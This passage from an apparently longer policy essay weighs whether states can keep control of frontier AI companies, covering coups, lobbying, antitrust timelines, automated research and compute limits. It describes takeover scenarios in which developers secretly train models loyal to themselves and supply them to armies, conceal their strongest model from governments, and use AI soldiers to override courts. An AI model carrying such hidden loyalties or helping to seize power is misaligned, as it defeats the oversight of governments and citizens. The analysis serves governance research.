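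*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could exploit this. The head of a company or a government could build an AI workforce that obeys only him. A developer could secretly train models to be loyal to him, sell them to an army and later use them against it. A few people could keep exclusive access to a model far better than anyone else's at hacking and strategy. Secret loyalty is the most worrying possibility for a state counting on seizure, because the troops it sends might be using the company's software.

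Anyone who tried this would have to trust the AI to hand over power after seizing it, and few people would be left who could force it to. That risk might deter a cautious executive, but probably not a desperate one. Developers could also train models to refuse and report unlawful orders, which might make AI more dependable than a frightened manager, but the state would need some way to check that they had done so.

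For now, AI companies need people who can refuse to cooperate. OpenAI says its staff set research priorities and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. Barnett points out that relatively few researchers can advance frontier AI, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing. A company would probably have the same difficulty until AI could replace those researchers.

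### Voters and legislators

A company could use its AI to turn the public against regulation. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restrictions and warns that AI-generated persuasion and propaganda could make their lobbying more effective. In one case the paper mentions, an AI company apparently paid for an AI-generated news site that set out to discredit critics. Such a campaign could backfire if people found out who was paying for it. But even a small effect could matter in a close vote, since moving one voter in a hundred to the other side turns a 51–49 win into a tie.

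Companies can also focus on persuading legislators. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how AI companies and politicians argue that safety rules would hand the lead to a rival country. OpenAI, for example, warned the American government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri replies that such leads are too brief to justify giving up oversight, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. This answer is reasonable for today's models, but it would be weaker if the leading AI could improve itself, because its lead might then grow.

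Public dependence may protect a company without lobbying. Barnett expects some people to oppose restrictions because they value AI companions or hope for medical breakthroughs, though job losses could turn others against the companies. An AI company could also become so large a part of the economy that a state could not safely challenge it. If private investment is a fifth of national output and one AI company makes a fifth of that investment, the company could cut output by 2 percent if it halved its investment.

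### Rival laboratories

Competition among AI companies currently favours the state. Akimitsu calculates a Herfindahl–Hirschman index of about 1,150 for the use of frontier models, about the same as a market divided equally among nine companies. American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800. A government in dispute with one laboratory can buy from another, and that laboratory may also be glad to give evidence against its competitor. Libya gained from a similar division among the oil companies.

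However, the index measures how much people use each company's models, so a company with a tenth of the users could still have the only superhuman model, especially if it kept the model for its own use. Competitors also sometimes unite against a government, as the oil companies did against Iran. OpenAI and Anthropic answered the National Security Agency's request about cryptography research with a joint statement.

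Faster research could turn a lead of a few months into a large gap in capability. Suppose one laboratory is six months ahead, and the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months. The leader's AI can handle tasks 2.8 times as long as its rival's. If that length doubled every month instead, the same six-month lead would let the leader's AI handle tasks 64 times as long. The government would still have a second supplier, but that supplier might not be able to match the first.

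### One lawsuit, several generations of AI

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so a new numbered generation appeared about every 26 months. It had GPT-6 by the autumn of 2026, little more than a year after GPT-5. The table shows how many generations would appear, at each rate, in the time three famous antitrust suits took.

| Case | From complaint to final order | Generations at one every 26 months | Generations at one a year |
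|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil, 1906–11 | 54 months | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| AT&T, 1974–82 | 93 months | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Microsoft, 1998–2002 | 54 months | 2.1 | 4.5 |

AT&T's breakup took effect 16 months after Judge Greene approved it, which would leave time for another generation of AI models at the faster rate. These counts are rough because companies choose their own version numbers.

Task length is a more direct measure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the evaluation group METR finds that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. Over 54 months, a one-hour task would grow to about 210 hours, or five weeks of work, at the slower rate and to nearly six years of work at the faster one. Neither trend is reliable that far ahead, so a judge would have to design a remedy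 without knowing which figure was closer.

AI is also doing more of the research that produces new models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, OpenAI's agents, working without human help, completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Anthropic estimated in September, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

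These figures do not mean that research is speeding up at the same rate. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every day of human work. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of research output, but OpenAI measured running time, not results. Agents were also much better at some jobs than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks involved in running models for users. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe its speed had doubled.

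Even so, an antitrust suit filed in December 2026 would end in June 2031 if it took as long as Microsoft's. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, more than three years earlier. The company would probably also be much richer by the end of the suit. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the company's annual revenue rate tripled in a year to more than $40 billion. If growth slowed to 30 percent a year, the rate would still reach about $130 billion over those 54 months. Buying the company instead could get more expensive with each year of delay. Investors' valuation of Anthropic rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026, according to Grogan.

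An antitrust suit is therefore unlikely to restrain a company whose AI is improving this fast, unless a court orders interim limits early. Emergency powers are much quicker. Soldiers carried Sewell Avery out of Montgomery Ward two days after Roosevelt's order, and Hegseth gave Anthropic a three-day deadline. But officials can act quickly only if they know what a company has built, and so far they learn most of that from the company.

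### Early control or escape

Writers who expect governments to act in time mostly think they will act gradually. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* describes a scenario in which a few officials visit each laboratory and politely ask to follow its progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human mental abilities. The officials could mention that laws on exporting military technology already give the government ways to punish a refusal. As the AI improved, they could move to soft nationalization, approving the laboratory's customers, vetting its staff and limiting its training runs, with government ownership as a last resort.

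The essay's examples suggest this might not work. Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons a great deal and missile technology somewhat, but they failed to control cryptography. Training AI requires scarce equipment, as making nuclear weapons does, but weights are as easy to copy as cryptographic software. Governments also change their minds. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) points out that the Trump administration declined to enforce the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which covered exports of advanced chips, and moved to rescind it. The Trump administration kept and adapted other controls on those chips.

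*AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, considers a more extreme outcome. If AGI quickly produced far more capable AI, the first project to build AGI might automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries and become a de facto world government. The note considers a private company the least likely project to get that far, because the company's own government would start with much greater force and could monitor or seize it. The note expects the government to intervene hurriedly if a private company builds AGI first.

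This argument assumes that the government would recognise the danger and that its forces would obey it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how a company might prevent the first by concealing its best model, and the second by supplying the army with models that secretly serve the company. A company that openly defies the government may therefore be less dangerous than one that supplies most of the government's software.

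Other authors worry that people could lose power without any coup. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). A government that relies on oil revenue has less reason to educate its people or listen to them, and AI could have the same effect if it replaced most workers. Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states and economies serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. That dependence could gradually fade as AI replaced people.

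Suppose a government collects $90 of every $100 in tax from people's wages and spending, and the rest from AI companies. A general strike that stopped people earning and spending would cost it $90. If the shares were reversed, the same strike would cost it $10, while a quarrel with the companies could cost it $90. Many attempts to recover power from companies began because workers, customers or small businesses demanded them, and governments would then have less need to listen. They might still listen, since Norway remains a democracy despite its large oil revenues, and people who lose their jobs keep their votes. But votes protect people only if officials and soldiers, or the AI systems that replace them, abide by election results.

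### A state that captures the AI

If a state did capture superhuman AI, the same reduced need for human cooperation could free its leaders from the control of their own courts and legislature. A president who wants to ignore a court judgment today needs thousands of people to go along with him. With AI soldiers and officials that followed his orders, he would need very few. He could also use AI to keep watch on every citizen.

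Forethought warns that the checks on a private company do not apply to a project run by its government. Other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment, but those are dangerous ways to limit a president's power. Forethought therefore prefers a temporary coalition of democracies, with votes weighted by country and fixed in advance so that no member could gain votes by rapidly increasing its population. Countries outside the coalition would receive a share of the benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty.

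A coalition would make it harder for one leader to take over, but its strongest member would have to give up some control while it was still ahead. A coalition would also take time to negotiate, so a government that seized a laboratory in an emergency would probably have sole control first and discuss sharing it afterwards.

### Acting in advance

Barnett recommends preparing before anyone builds a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments would bring large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and ban training runs above a certain amount of computing. They would also need to restrict some research, because better methods let developers train equally capable models while staying under a fixed limit. Estimates of how much the computing needed for a given level of AI falls each year range from threefold to sixtyfold. At the slower rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips to train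 today could be trained in the same time on about 700 chips after four and a half years. At the faster rate, one chip would be enough less than three years from now.

A limit on what AI can do would avoid this problem, but it would be hard to define. Barnett points out that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, often miss important abilities, so officials cannot easily turn a test score into a level of risk. Belfield notes that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Governments would probably need to limit both abilities and computing, with the computing limit set low enough to allow for unexpected abilities.

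Limits also have to cover more than the newest model. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026, the computing power it allocated to them fell by 59 percent in a week, but about 85 percent of the freed computing power went to its other models.

Outside evaluators could give a government some of the knowledge it lacks. Barnett suggests stationing inspectors permanently at AI companies, as the US does at nuclear plants, interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers. Belfield describes a way to look for secret training runs by sending coded questions to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with such a run. These checks can detect hidden activity without showing the inspector the company's data, but they cannot establish that a model is safe. Barnett also concedes that nobody knows how to recognise the point after which control would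 be impossible.

Some developers say they want this kind of preparation. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown, and that Anthropic thinks the world should have the option to pause frontier development. These statements are useful to legislators now, but they would not bind a company that later opposed a particular limit.

Public computing capacity would help most with keeping services going. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models jointly with companies. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes public AI infrastructure and oversight bodies that can demand evidence. A state with its own computers and engineers could test a company's model and keep essential services running during a dispute. It would not need to match the largest company to do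 this. But a president who controlled all the public computers could use them to escape oversight, so courts and the legislature would need their own experts and computers.

Belfield would also let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. This could restore something like the East India Company's expiring charter. A company that needs new chips every few years would have to keep asking for permission, and the government could change the terms each time. This check would work only while progress depends on new chips, and only if the governments that control the supply cooperate.
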